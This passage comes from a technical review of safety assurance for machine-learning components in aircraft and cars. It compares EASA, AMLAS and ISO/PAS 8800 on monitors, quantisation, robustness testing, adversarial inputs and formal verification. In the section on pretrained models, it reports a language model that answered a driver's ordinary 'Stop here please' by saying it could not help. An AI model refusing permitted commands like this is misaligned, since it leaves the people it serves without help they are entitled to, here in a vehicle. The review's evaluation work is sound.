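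However, EASA's method of measuring bias and variance under LM-08 could fail to detect a network that performs poorly on new data. EASA defines them as the mean and statistical variance of the "in-sample error", which it describes under LM-04 as the error on the training data. A network that memorised every training image would have no such error in any run, so both figures would be zero even if the network were useless on new images. The methods EASA suggests under LM-07 avoid this problem by testing on data left out of training.

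An adequate justification for choosing network B might include these points:

- The task needs a model that can extract features from images, so the team considered neural networks and rejected decision trees.
- The team trained each candidate five times, with different starting weights and different drives left out, and reports all the results.
- B meets the six-in-12 requirement on the car's own computer. A scores higher but is too slow.
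- The loss function gives extra weight to people within 50 metres, because the safety requirement concerns them.
- B is worse than A at finding people who are more than 60% hidden. The team has told the engineers responsible for the braking system, who have added a radar check.

A reviewer can dispute any of these points, and the last one connects the model's architecture to the system's.

Both AMLAS and EASA allow developers to prefer simpler models. Hawkins and colleagues describe an example where developers add a penalty for each neuron to get the simplest model that meets the safety requirements. EASA accepts a simpler model with higher bias if it still meets its performance targets, because it is usually easier to train and explain and may work better on new data. Even a simple image network can have millions of weights, though, so a simpler model may still be too complex for anyone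 to understand how it produces its outputs.

### Explanations as evidence

EASA asks applicants to identify the people other than users who need explanations of the system, such as engineers, regulators and accident investigators (EXP-01). Applicants then establish what each group needs (EXP-02) and choose suitable methods (EXP-03). The explanations should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help find remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour.

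Some methods explain the model as a whole, for example by generating the images that most strongly activate one part of a network. Others explain a single result, such as a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced that result. Suppose the maps for the pedestrian detector often highlight the white stripes of a crossing instead of the person. Engineers could then test the detector on people who cross elsewhere. The test result would be stronger evidence than the maps, which are most useful for suggesting what to test. Maps that highlighted the person would offer only weak reassurance, because the network might still depend on the stripes in other images.

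EASA describes its suggested methods as illustrative, and AMLAS has no list of explainability objectives comparable to EASA's. Hawkins and colleagues suggest decision trees for some medical tasks with few variables, because clinicians can follow the reasons for a decision. They also suggest testing explanations on people. For example, verifiers could show clinicians the map that an eye-disease system draws of a scan, but not the system's diagnosis, to find out whether they can interpret the map.

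Investigators also need records, so under EXP-09 the runway finder should provide a way to record the operational data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards. The recorder does not have to be part of the AI system. Pilots need explanations during the flight, and under EXP-15 the applicant should consider how much time they have, because a long explanation is little use a few seconds before landing.

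### Moving the model to its target hardware

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and run it on a smaller computer in the vehicle. They freeze the weights, remove the parts needed only for training, and convert the file to a format the smaller computer can use. EASA asks the applicant to identify each of these changes and check its effects (IMP-04).

Developers may also need to shrink the network. Pruning removes parts that contribute little, and quantisation stores numbers less precisely. For example, a weight that normally takes 32 bits may have to be stored in eight, which allow only 256 values. If those values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.1234 becomes about 0.1216. A network with 25 million weights shrinks from 100 megabytes to 25, but every rounding error can affect the result. The confidence score for a half-hidden child might drop from 0.51 to 0.49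 and fall below the detection threshold.

EASA requires the applicant to assess an optimisation as part of training and verification if it affects the model's behaviour (LM-06); otherwise, the applicant can make it during implementation. EASA gives quantisation as an example of an optimisation that affects behaviour and the choice of a fixed-point number format as an example of one that does not, but quantising a network often means converting it to fixed-point numbers. Whether a conversion counts as affecting behaviour therefore depends on the tolerances that the applicant sets under IMP-01 for differences between the original and converted models.

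Those tolerances need a safety justification. If the converted detector misses 20 more pedestrians out of 10,000, its detection rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the effect on safety could be serious if all 20 are children close to the car. The team should therefore compare the two models on individual images as well as on average. Under IMP-06, the team should also provide evidence that the conversion preserved the model's important properties, which EASA expects to require specialised methods such as mathematical proof.

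The comparison of training and target platforms under IMP-07 includes their mathematical libraries. The applicant can skip this comparison if it verifies all the model's properties on the target platform.

EASA expects existing software guidance to be mostly sufficient for the code, with additions for problems such as memory management. Existing hardware guidance covers custom chips and programmable logic chips, but not graphics processing units (GPUs), which many developers use to run neural networks. Tasks on a GPU can delay one another in complicated ways, so its timing is hard to predict. A detector might process a million test frames in under 30 milliseconds each and then take 60 milliseconds when another program needs the same memory. Testing on the target hardware would help but may not produce the worst case. EASA says GPUs will need their own guidance. Until then, an applicant has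 a clearer route to approval with a chip that existing guidance covers, even if that means using a smaller network.

AMLAS deals with this more briefly. The team checks its assumptions about the target hardware when it integrates the model, and may need a different model if the hardware is not powerful enough. Teams would do better to measure the speed of candidate models on the target hardware before choosing one, since a late change would force them to repeat much of the work.

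### Redundancy and its limits

Under AMLAS, a conventional backup can lighten the requirement on the ML component, but the extent depends on whether the two fail together. If the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But if heavy rain, present in 5% of encounters, causes half of each sensor's misses, each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians in heavy rain and about 0.5% otherwise. Both then miss the same person about once in 1,900 encounters, even if their failures are otherwise independent. The developer therefore needs evidence about the conditions that impair both sensors, as well as each one's average performance.

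Monitors have a similar weakness. EASA asks for checks on whether the inputs are inside the ODD (EXP-05), whether the outputs are within performance limits (EXP-06) and whether the component's confidence is high enough (EXP-07). Hawkins and colleagues also require the system to monitor the model's internal states. O'Brien suggests comparing the network's internal representation of each new input with the patterns that engineers expect. Each kind of check can miss something:

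| What the monitor checks | What it might catch | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An image that is too dark for the ODD | An unusual pedestrian in good light |
| Internal state | An image unlike any in the training data | A person whom the network represents much like a statue |
| Confidence | A doubtful detection | A confident mistake |
| Output over time | A pedestrian who suddenly disappears | A pedestrian whom the detector never found |
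| Agreement with radar | An object that the camera missed | A person whom rain hides from both |

### A monitor experiment

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor that tracks outputs over time on YOLOv4, a widely used object-detection network, in a driving simulator. The monitor checked that any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead had a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They translated this rule into a formal language and generated the monitor's code from it. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processing time as the network.

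In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without any internal warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. In one case, the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in low sun, and the monitor raised an alarm because a tracked pedestrian had disappeared.

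In both of the failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor relied on the detector to identify pedestrians, so it had nothing to check. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian a "statue". A monitor in a car could not enforce this rule without another way to identify people. Radar might at least show that something was in the road, but another camera network trained on the same images might make the same mistake.

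The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If each run represents one encounter with a pedestrian, that is up to one false alarm in every 28 encounters, far too many if each one triggers an emergency stop. Some of the alarms they count as successes might not justify a stop either. In one, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but it never lost the person, so slowing down slightly might be a better response.

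The monitor must also act in time. The car in the earlier example needs about 43 metres to stop from 60 km/h on a wet road, so a rule that takes effect at 30 metres would be too late. With the same brakes, the car could stop within 30 metres only from about 49 km/h or less, with no time for the monitor to detect a problem. A developer would have to extend the rule's range or lower the permitted speed.

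### When protection can make up for missing evidence

SRM-01 and SRM-02 make these design choices unusually important in aviation, because extra protection can make up for partly met objectives on learning and explainability. EASA asks applicants to decide whether they need this protection by considering how well they have met those objectives, any experience in service, the AI Level and the criticality of the component.

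Suppose the runway finder's developers cannot adequately explain how their network distinguishes runways from roads. They could add a conventional monitor that compares the detected position with satellite navigation and an airport database. If the two positions differ too much, the display removes the guidance and the pilot continues without it. The monitor does not use the camera, so it should catch cases where the network mistakes a road for a runway. The monitor would be much less useful if the company sold the finder for landings without satellite navigation.

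EASA says the safety requirements for such protection may include independence from the ML component. Always requiring independence would be safer when a monitor makes up for missing evidence about a network, because a check on the network's own confidence depends on the same training that the applicant could not fully justify. EASA also mentions letting users switch the function off so that wrong outputs do not distract them. This helps only when users can recognise a wrong output, which may be difficult for a pilot flying in cloud.

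The developer must justify the fallback separately. Yang and Wang distinguish between stopping safely, switching to a backup that keeps the system working, and continuing with reduced performance. A car can often slow down, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. If the pilot is the fallback, the developer must show that the pilot will notice the warning and have time to respond.

### Pretrained models

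Developers often start with an image network that has already learned to recognise edges, colours and shapes from a large collection of images, then train it further on their own task instead of training one from scratch. EASA's guidance calls this further training transfer learning, and most of the usual data and learning objectives still apply to it. The applicant must also analyse whether the original model suits the component's requirements (RU-02) and prepare to deactivate any unused functions (RU-03).

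RU-03 makes sense for ordinary software, where a developer can disable a menu option or remove a block of code. In a neural network, developers can deactivate an output much more easily than the learned behaviour behind it, because the same weights may help to recognise pedestrians, dogs and statues. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a statue, a developer can block the output "statue", but the network may still fail to identify the pedestrian.

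EASA has different rules for a finished model that the applicant buys or downloads. The applicant first assesses whether the model's purpose, ODD, performance, documentation and licence suit the new use (RU-01). LM-02 does not apply, so the applicant need not justify the supplier's loss function or settings. For several other objectives, including those on bias, variance and reproducibility, the applicant can rely on the supplier's documents. If the documents are inadequate, the applicant must meet the objectives itself, which could be impossible if the model's training data and methods are secret.

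EASA's data rules are lenient for a finished model, because the objectives on collecting and preparing data apply only to the applicant's test set. A company that trains its own detector must document the training images, but one that buys a detector may not have to, unless EASA requires equivalent documents under RU-01. The buyer also cannot easily show that the supplier did not train on the test images. One solution is to collect new test images after the supplier has finished training, on roads unlikely to appear in older collections.

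These problems are greatest for foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied datasets for many possible uses. Large language models are the best-known kind. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by researchers at York and Jaguar Land Rover, points out that a carmaker using such a model doesn't control its data or training, so the choice of model and the monitoring around it matter more. The carmaker can also give the model written instructions, but must rely on the same model to follow them.

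The researchers tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into actions by the car. They gave each model the same 30 commands and compared its choices with those of simple keyword rules.

| Model | Choices matching the rules | Longest response | Distance travelled in that time at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 | 4.6 seconds | 64 metres |
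| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 | 4.5 seconds | 63 metres |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 5.2 seconds | 73 metres |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 | 105.1 seconds | 1.5 kilometres |

The scores are a poor basis for choosing a model. With 30 commands, chance could easily explain the difference between 17 and 21. The keyword rules were also sometimes wrong. For example, they responded to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane. The researchers did not treat the rules' responses as correct answers, and used the test only to show that dangerous failures can happen. All four models are now old, and newer ones may respond faster.

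Individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not help. It was also the fastest model, averaging 1.8 seconds, so a developer choosing on speed alone would have picked it.

EASA has no settled guidance for generative models, including large language models. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the draft rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend them to generative AI later. In September 2026, EASA still listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion.

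Ordinary software around the model can still prevent some failures. In one Talk2Drive test, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. The speech-recognition program produced no text, but Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a change to the left lane. A check that rejected empty commands would have prevented this, and the carmaker could write and verify that check without knowing anything about the model's training.

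## What counts as evidence of robustness

Under all three frameworks, developers need evidence that a component can cope with inputs unlike those it learned from, such as an empty command given to a voice-controlled car or a blurred or foggy image given to a pedestrian detector. But the frameworks use "robustness" to mean different things, so evidence that satisfies one may leave gaps under another.

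### Stability and robustness

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02 of the concept paper) treats stability and robustness as separate properties. A stable model gives nearly the same result when its input changes slightly in expected ways, such as through camera noise. A robust model behaves acceptably in adverse conditions. Engineers could test the runway finder's robustness by giving it an image taken in fog and checking whether it finds the runway. They could then test its stability by adding a little camera noise to the same image and checking whether the answer changes. They need both tests because a network that never found a runway in fog would still pass the stability test.

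AMLAS uses the single term "robustness" for what EASA separates into stability and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues define it as performing well on inputs that are "different but similar to those present in the training data". This covers changes in the environment, such as flooded roads, and in the system, such as a failed sensor. The MLEAP Consortium found that the general AI standards from ISO and the IEC also tend to put both properties under one name. A carmaker could therefore present many "robustness" tests, all of which EASA would call stability tests.

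Under AMLAS, developers derive robustness requirements from the hazards of the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues suggest identifying these requirements by listing the ways in which inputs can vary: differences between the people or objects, outside factors such as weather and sensor limits, and known weaknesses of the technology. In one of their examples, the component must perform as required across a defined range of lighting. In another, it must identify a person in any pose. The pose requirement is much harder to verify because someone still has to decide which poses to test and whether they include a person lying in the road.

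Under ISO/PAS 8800, the limits come from the AI safety requirements in clause 9, and developers test against them under clause 12. The cap on lost accuracy in the hands-free driving example is one such limit.

| Framework | Where | What varies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | LM-11 | Training data, starting weights, optimisation method and settings | An analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is |
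| EASA | LM-12, repeated on the deployed model under IMP-09 | Inputs, through expected disturbances such as sensor noise | Tests throughout the ODD, in normal and extreme cases |
| EASA | LM-13, repeated on the deployed model under IMP-10 | Conditions, including extreme cases and inputs outside the ODD | Tests in adverse conditions; LM-13 also covers adversarial inputs |
| AMLAS | Stages 2 and 5 | Whatever the robustness requirements name | At least one test or proof for each requirement, independent of the developers |
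| ISO/PAS 8800 | Clauses 9 and 12 | Whatever the AI safety requirements name | Test results for each requirement, first on the component alone and then in the larger system |

EASA's means of compliance for LM-13 include adversarial inputs, which are deliberately chosen to make the model fail, but those for IMP-10, the second round of tests, do not mention them. Converting a network for the aircraft's computer changes its arithmetic slightly, and adversarial inputs exploit slight changes, so applicants would do well to repeat the adversarial tests after conversion.

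### Retraining with altered data

Under LM-11, the applicant analyses how much the result of training depends on chance and on small changes to the data. For the runway finder, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Train ten networks that differ only in their random starting weights.
2. Train ten more, replacing a different 1% of the training images each time.
3. Train another ten, giving a different 1% of the images wrong labels each time.
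4. Run all 30 networks on the same validation images, and compare both their scores and the images on which they fail.

Scores alone can look reassuring even when the networks behave quite differently. Suppose each of the first ten networks misses 3% of runways. If they all miss the same images, the team has found a specific weakness to investigate. If each misses a random 3%, at least one of the ten fails on about 26% of the images, and which images the team's chosen network misses depends largely on chance.

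Only one of these networks will be used in flight, with its weights frozen, so tests on that network are stronger evidence about its safety. The retraining experiment is more useful when the company has to update the network, perhaps because airports have installed new lights. If training is stable, the new network is less likely to lose abilities the old one had. AMLAS has no separate requirement of this kind, although its development log could include the experiment.

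### Noise, fog and extreme cases

EASA expects the disturbances in stability tests to be representative of the ODD. The team would therefore first measure real noise, for example by photographing a still scene many times with the aircraft's camera. It would then add noise of that size to the test images and check whether the detected runway moves.

Random noise rarely produces the worst pattern. If one noise pattern in 100 makes the network fail to detect the runway in a particular image, 20 random patterns have only an 18% chance of exposing the problem. The team would need about 300 patterns for a 95% chance and would have to repeat the test for every image.

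Fog, rain and blur change an image much more than noise does. Hawkins and colleagues describe tools called contextual mutators, which imitate effects such as the blur from dirt on a lens. Engineers can increase the blur until the network fails to meet its requirement, then relate that level of blur to something they can measure in the real world.

The same approach works for fog. Suppose a pedestrian detector must find 90% of people. It finds 96% in clear air, but in artificial fog it finds 93% when visibility is 400 metres and 85% when it is 200 metres. The team could limit the ODD to visibility of at least 400 metres or collect more foggy images and retrain. Before relying on the artificial fog results, it should check some of them against photographs taken in real fog, because real fog also scatters the light from headlamps and leaves drops on the lens. If the detector found only 84% of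 people in real fog at 400 metres, the artificial fog results would be unreliable at every level of visibility.

AMLAS requires evidence on the relevant combinations of conditions as well as on each condition separately. For the pedestrian detector, the possible combinations are the 144,000 cells of the grid described earlier, so in practice the team has to choose which ones to test and defend the choice.

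Engineers often use "edge case" for a situation with one parameter at a rare or extreme value, and "corner case" for one that combines several. If the runway finder's ODD had five parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, there would be 2⁵ = 32 corners. Some of these combinations may be impossible, and EASA expects the applicant to identify those while defining the ODD. EASA also asks for tests at singular points, where a small change in the situation can produce a jump in the numbers that describe it. A compass bearing jumps from 359° to 0° as an aircraft turns through north.

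Failures can also occur between the extremes. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a network predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and rainfall. Verifiers test it at evenly spaced values and find it safe at all but three points. They then need more data around those three points to find where the unsafe regions begin. A reviewer should also be less confident about the inputs between the points that passed, because an equally small unsafe region could lie there.

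The tools DeepXplore and DeepTest record which of a network's neurons become active during testing, by analogy with code coverage. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the analogy is loose but think the tools can help identify inputs that are unusual compared with the training data. High neuron coverage would still be weak evidence of robustness, since a neuron can be active whether the network's answer is right or wrong.

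The MLEAP Consortium sorts changes to images into five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. For the pedestrian detector, these could be camera noise, a foggy day, a person in an unusual costume, a dense crowd, and a child who runs out from behind a van. A developer who tests only noise and blur has covered little beyond the first two levels. Scenario-level tests require sequences of images rather than single photographs.

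### Inputs outside the operational design domain

EASA also wants to know how the model responds to inputs it was never meant to handle. Accuracy is often the wrong measure for these inputs. If the runway finder receives a photograph of a motorway, it should report no runway. If it receives a snow-covered runway and its ODD excludes snow, the safest response may be a warning, even if the network marks the runway correctly. Engineers therefore have to define acceptable behaviour before testing.

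They also need two results: the share of unsuitable images that the component rejects, and the share of suitable images that it rejects by mistake. The second is needed because a component that rejected every image would score perfectly on the first. The choice of unsuitable images matters just as much. Photographs of kitchens are easy to reject, but a runway under a thin layer of snow looks much more like the training images and is more likely to occur in service.

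A network's performance can fall when its surroundings change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest of three sign-recognition networks trained on German signs was 96.45% accurate on German test images, 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed every type of sign without a German equivalent. A classifier like this always chooses one of its 43 classes, so it needs a separate check to recognise that a sign is foreign.

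Nobody can sample every input from outside the operational design domain (ODD), so tests with such inputs can support a claim that the component rejects particular kinds of unsuitable input, such as snow or a covered lens, but not that it rejects all of them. The runtime monitors that EASA requires have the same limitation.

### Adversarial inputs

A common way to find adversarial inputs is projected gradient descent. For the pedestrian detector, it works like this:

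1. Start with an image in which the detector finds a pedestrian.
2. Calculate whether making each pixel brighter or darker would lower the pedestrian's confidence score.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, without moving any pixel more than a fixed distance from its original value.
4. Repeat until the detector misses the person or the time runs out, then try again from a different random starting point.

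For one group of networks in the verification competition, the team behind α,β-CROWN, one of the competing tools, searched for failures on each image using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Even a search this thorough can miss failures, and another set of problems in the competition contains some that its designers deliberately made hard for this method to find. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence that failures are hard to find, but not proof that there are none.

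Adversarial inputs are chosen to make the detector fail, unlike fog or camera noise, so an adversarial failure is a poor indication of how often the detector will fail by chance. Such a failure matters more if someone could attack the system, for example by putting a specially designed sticker on a road sign. It can also expose a weakness that developers can correct. EASA suggests adding the adversarial inputs to the data and retraining the model to make it more robust, but warns that returning to an earlier step may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one. Retraining may also reduce performance, as Hawkins and colleagues note that developers sometimes have to trade performance for robustness.

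### Proving that small changes are harmless

Formal verification can replace a search for failures with a mathematical proof that none exist within stated limits. The usual property is local robustness. A model f is locally robust at an input x if no input within a distance ε of x changes the output by more than a tolerance δ:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every position i

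For an image, xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel in one colour. For a classifier, the property is usually the simpler requirement that the class stay the same.

A very small network shows how a proof of robustness can work. It has two inputs, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. One neuron calculates a − b, and another calculates a + b − 0.8. The output is the first result minus the second, plus 0.35. The network reports a pedestrian if the output is above zero. For this input, the output is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.35, so the network reports a pedestrian. The proof must show that it would still do so if each input changed by up to 0.1.

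The inputs can now range from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.3 to 0.5, so each neuron can produce anything from 0 to 0.4. In the worst case, the output is 0 − 0.4 + 0.35 = −0.05, which would be a missed pedestrian. But this case cannot happen, because the first neuron reaches 0 only when a is 0.5, and the second reaches 0.4 only when a is 0.7. Calculating each neuron's range separately made the result too pessimistic.

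The verifier can fix this by splitting the range of a at 0.6. If a is between 0.5 and 0.6, both neurons lie between 0 and 0.3, so the output is at least 0 − 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.05. If a is between 0.6 and 0.7, both lie between 0.1 and 0.4, so the output is at least 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.05. The output is above zero in both halves, so the proof is complete and covers infinitely many inputs, which no finite set of tests could do.

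In a large network, the pessimism grows from layer to layer, and the verifier may need an enormous number of splits. A draft specification on verifying AI systems, which went back to its committee in October 2025, describes the resulting trade-off (ISO/IEC, 2025). A method is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can confirm every true property. Abstract interpretation, which uses simplified ranges like those above, is sound but may fail to confirm a true property. Solvers instead turn the network and the opposite of the desired property into equations and inequalities, then look for a solution. If there is none, the property holds. Solvers are more precise but scale less well to large networks.

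For a safety argument, soundness matters more. An inconclusive answer costs time, while a false proof could put an unsafe network on the road.

### Why these proofs do not cover the ODD

Proofs of local robustness apply only to the neighbourhoods of the images that the team chose, and these neighbourhoods are tiny compared with ordinary changes in a street scene. Their size is a bigger obstacle than computing time. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, one computer could attempt proofs for 10,000 test images in less than 12 days.

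Suppose a verifier proves that the detector's output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 0.1) stands in front of a white wall (brightness 0.9). If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels along the edge of the coat change by 0.8, more than 13 times the limit. The proof may therefore not cover the next video frame, even though a human would hardly notice the difference. Hawkins and colleagues likewise point out that a proof about pixel changes of less than 0.06 is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

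More samples would not help much. The team would need at least 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ proofs to cover every possible colour image of just 52 by 52 pixels with neighbourhoods of this size. Almost none of those images would look like a street, but nobody can list the ones that would.

A proof of local robustness also does not show that the output is correct. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a statue, the verifier may prove that the network will make the same mistake on every similar image.

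Engineers can verify more when a model has few inputs. Neural-network versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, use only five numbers describing the two aircraft to choose a turn. Verifiers can prove properties across whole ranges of those numbers, for instance that the system never gives a contradictory instruction in a region where it should give a particular one. The MLEAP Consortium found that engineers can verify mostly local properties, with exceptions for some models with few dimensions.

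Researchers have tried to bring this advantage to images. In one of the competition's problems, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The researchers put an image generator in front of the network, so that the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then prove properties over a range of positions and headings, which are the kind of parameters that an ODD contains. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to puddles on the taxiway if the generator never produces them. AMLAS requires an argument that such a formal model is valid but gives no further guidance on how to make that argument.

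### How large a network the tools can verify

Since 2020, research teams have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In July 2025, seven tools attempted up to 25 sets of problems, each with its own time limits. These examples show the range:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Input values | What the property covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a turn for a drone (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of the aircraft's positions and speeds |
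| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Changes of 5–40% in 2 to 16 inputs, among others |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of 1/255 in every pixel |
| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera movements as small as 0.01 millimetres |
| Classifying small photographs with a more conventional network | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to the pixels |
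| Classifying larger photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

Tool developers, universities and companies proposed these networks, and the tools may not have solved every problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It scored the maximum of 1,600 points when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences, so no tool did better on any of the 16 sets in that part. It therefore settled at least some problems for an image classifier with 3.6 million parameters. VGG16 was in the other part. Some of its problems involved only one pixel, and solving one of those would not show that tools can prove a network of that size robust to noise across the whole image.

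The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. One set included artificial networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet their designers had already cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. These transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, too few for any safety function. However, the designers had removed many of the easiest problems, so the competition results may understate what the tools can do on a typical image. The tools may also have improved since July 2025.

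The closest problem to pedestrian detection used a simplified version of YOLOv2, an object-detection network. Its images were 52 by 52 pixels, less than one seven-hundredth as many pixels as in a high-definition frame. The formal property required at least one box to still predict the same object with enough confidence. Kaulen and colleagues mention no limit on how far the box may move. A car could brake too late if the detector placed a pedestrian a metre to the left, so this property would not be enough for the braking system. Developers could not justify it under AMLAS, which requires them to justify that a formal property represents the safety requirement.

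The tools can also be wrong. Under the strict rules, three of the seven gave incorrect results or failed to supply a valid counterexample: SobolBox 55 times, NeuralSAT five times and CORA twice. SobolBox relies on sampling, so its "proofs" are not certain. With the allowance for rounding, the counts rose to 437 for SobolBox, 17 for NeuralSAT and 20 for CORA, and two more tools had errors. α,β-CROWN had no errors under either rule.

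The allowance was necessary because the same input sometimes produced slightly different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample could work on one computer and fail on another. Similarly, a proof about the network on a developer's computer may not hold exactly on the aircraft's, so EASA has good reason to want stability tests on the deployed model. An applicant who relies on a verifier should also have to show that the tool is trustworthy, or use one whose proofs a separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

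### What MLEAP found

EASA expected the MLEAP project to refine its means of compliance for robustness, as it did for data. The MLEAP Consortium compared three groups of methods. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement of the model's outputs. Statistical methods apply performance measures to a large set of test data. Formal methods include the proofs described above.

| What engineers want to establish | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
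|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable; the algorithm is probably too large |
| Stability of the trained or deployed model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistical methods |
| Which states the whole system could reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
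| Use on a large scale | Needs people | Works by sampling | Works locally |

The consortium calls this an *a priori* assessment, so the ratings reflect its judgement of the methods, not its experimental results. The ratings also partly conflict with the consortium's text, which describes empirical methods as moderately suitable for every property. The table is more convincing, because a field trial of one trained network cannot show what would have happened if the developers had trained it differently.

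The experiments covered the project's three aviation tasks and examples from space, cars and healthcare. The consortium concluded from the results that applicants can apply EASA's stability and robustness requirements in practice, and it recommended combining methods. For example, a team could use statistical tests to find conditions in which the runway finder is weak, then try to prove local robustness for images from those conditions. This is a sensible way to use resource-intensive proofs. But the consortium's conclusion about feasibility does not establish whether models that meet the requirements will fail less often in service.

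In one of the aviation tasks, a system that transcribes air traffic control instructions must get no more than 10% of words wrong regardless of noise, speaking speed or accent, including French and Chinese accents. This wording means that an average below 10% is not enough. Suppose the system gets 7% of words wrong for the accents in 80% of messages and 20% wrong for the rest. The average is 9.6%, but the system exceeds the limit for the second group. The applicant should therefore report the result for each condition separately.

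### Who sets the pass mark

EASA does not specify how stable or robust a model has to be. Under LM-02, the applicant chooses the measures and the acceptable levels, which EASA says generally depend on the use. The disturbances in stability tests should represent the ODD, which limits the applicant's choice of their size, but the applicant still decides how much the output may change.

A single limit for all of aviation would make little sense, because the same loss of accuracy can be harmless in one system and serious in another. The earlier braking example shows how much depends on the system around the model. The car needs the detector to find a pedestrian in at least six of 12 frames. If errors in different frames are independent, which is optimistic, the results are:

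| Share of frames in which the detector finds the person | Encounters in which it fails the six-in-12 requirement |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 80% | About 1 in 260 |
| 70% | About 1 in 26 |

A developer might propose allowing heavy rain to reduce the detection rate by up to ten percentage points, from 90% to 80%. That reduction would make failures almost 80 times as frequent in heavy rain. If 5% of encounters took place in such rain, they would account for about four-fifths of all failures.

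AMLAS handles this better in principle because engineers derive the model's limit from the hazard and the acceptable risk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking the acceptable risk from an existing system, existing standards or the views of experts and users. Those sources may disagree, so the developer still has to make a judgement, but a reviewer can see where the developer made it.

EASA's process has a partial safeguard. The levels set under LM-02 can count as derived requirements, which the applicant must pass to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. Those engineers can check whether the ten-point allowance is safe for the braking system. If the applicant wants to relax a target the model has missed, the same engineers should have to approve the new limit before anyone repeats the test.

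## How test results support a claimed failure rate

A developer whose component passes its robustness tests still has to show how often it will fail in service. Safety engineers set limits on failures per hour or per demand (each time the system has to act), whereas test results usually give the share of images the model gets right. A pedestrian detector that is right in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second, makes 1,080 mistakes an hour, and the danger depends on whether those mistakes are scattered or consecutive.

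Conventional software does not have this problem because engineers set numerical failure targets only for hardware, in both aircraft and cars. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components as well.

### What the frameworks ask for

AMLAS links test results to the claimed failure rate through its safety argument. Engineers derive the component's requirements from the hazard, as in the stop-sign example, and the developer must justify that the verification images are sufficient to test those requirements. AMLAS leaves the number of images to the developer.

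When the safety assessment needs numbers, EASA expects performance measures to give a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure (objective SA-01). The applicant also provides a quantified limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error in development and its error in operation (LM-04), and checks that limit against the test set (LM-14). The safety assessment then adds a margin for the gap. For example, if the runway finder is allowed to miss up to 5% of images in service and the gap is at most 1.4 percentage points, it can miss no more than 3.6% in development.

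EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. It also warns that these errors are averages. Pai finds that the guidance does not explain how to turn a safety target into a performance requirement or which values are acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800 starts later in the process, with safety requirements that someone has already allocated to the AI system.

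### From a safety target to an error rate per image

Pai works through the missing step for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign:

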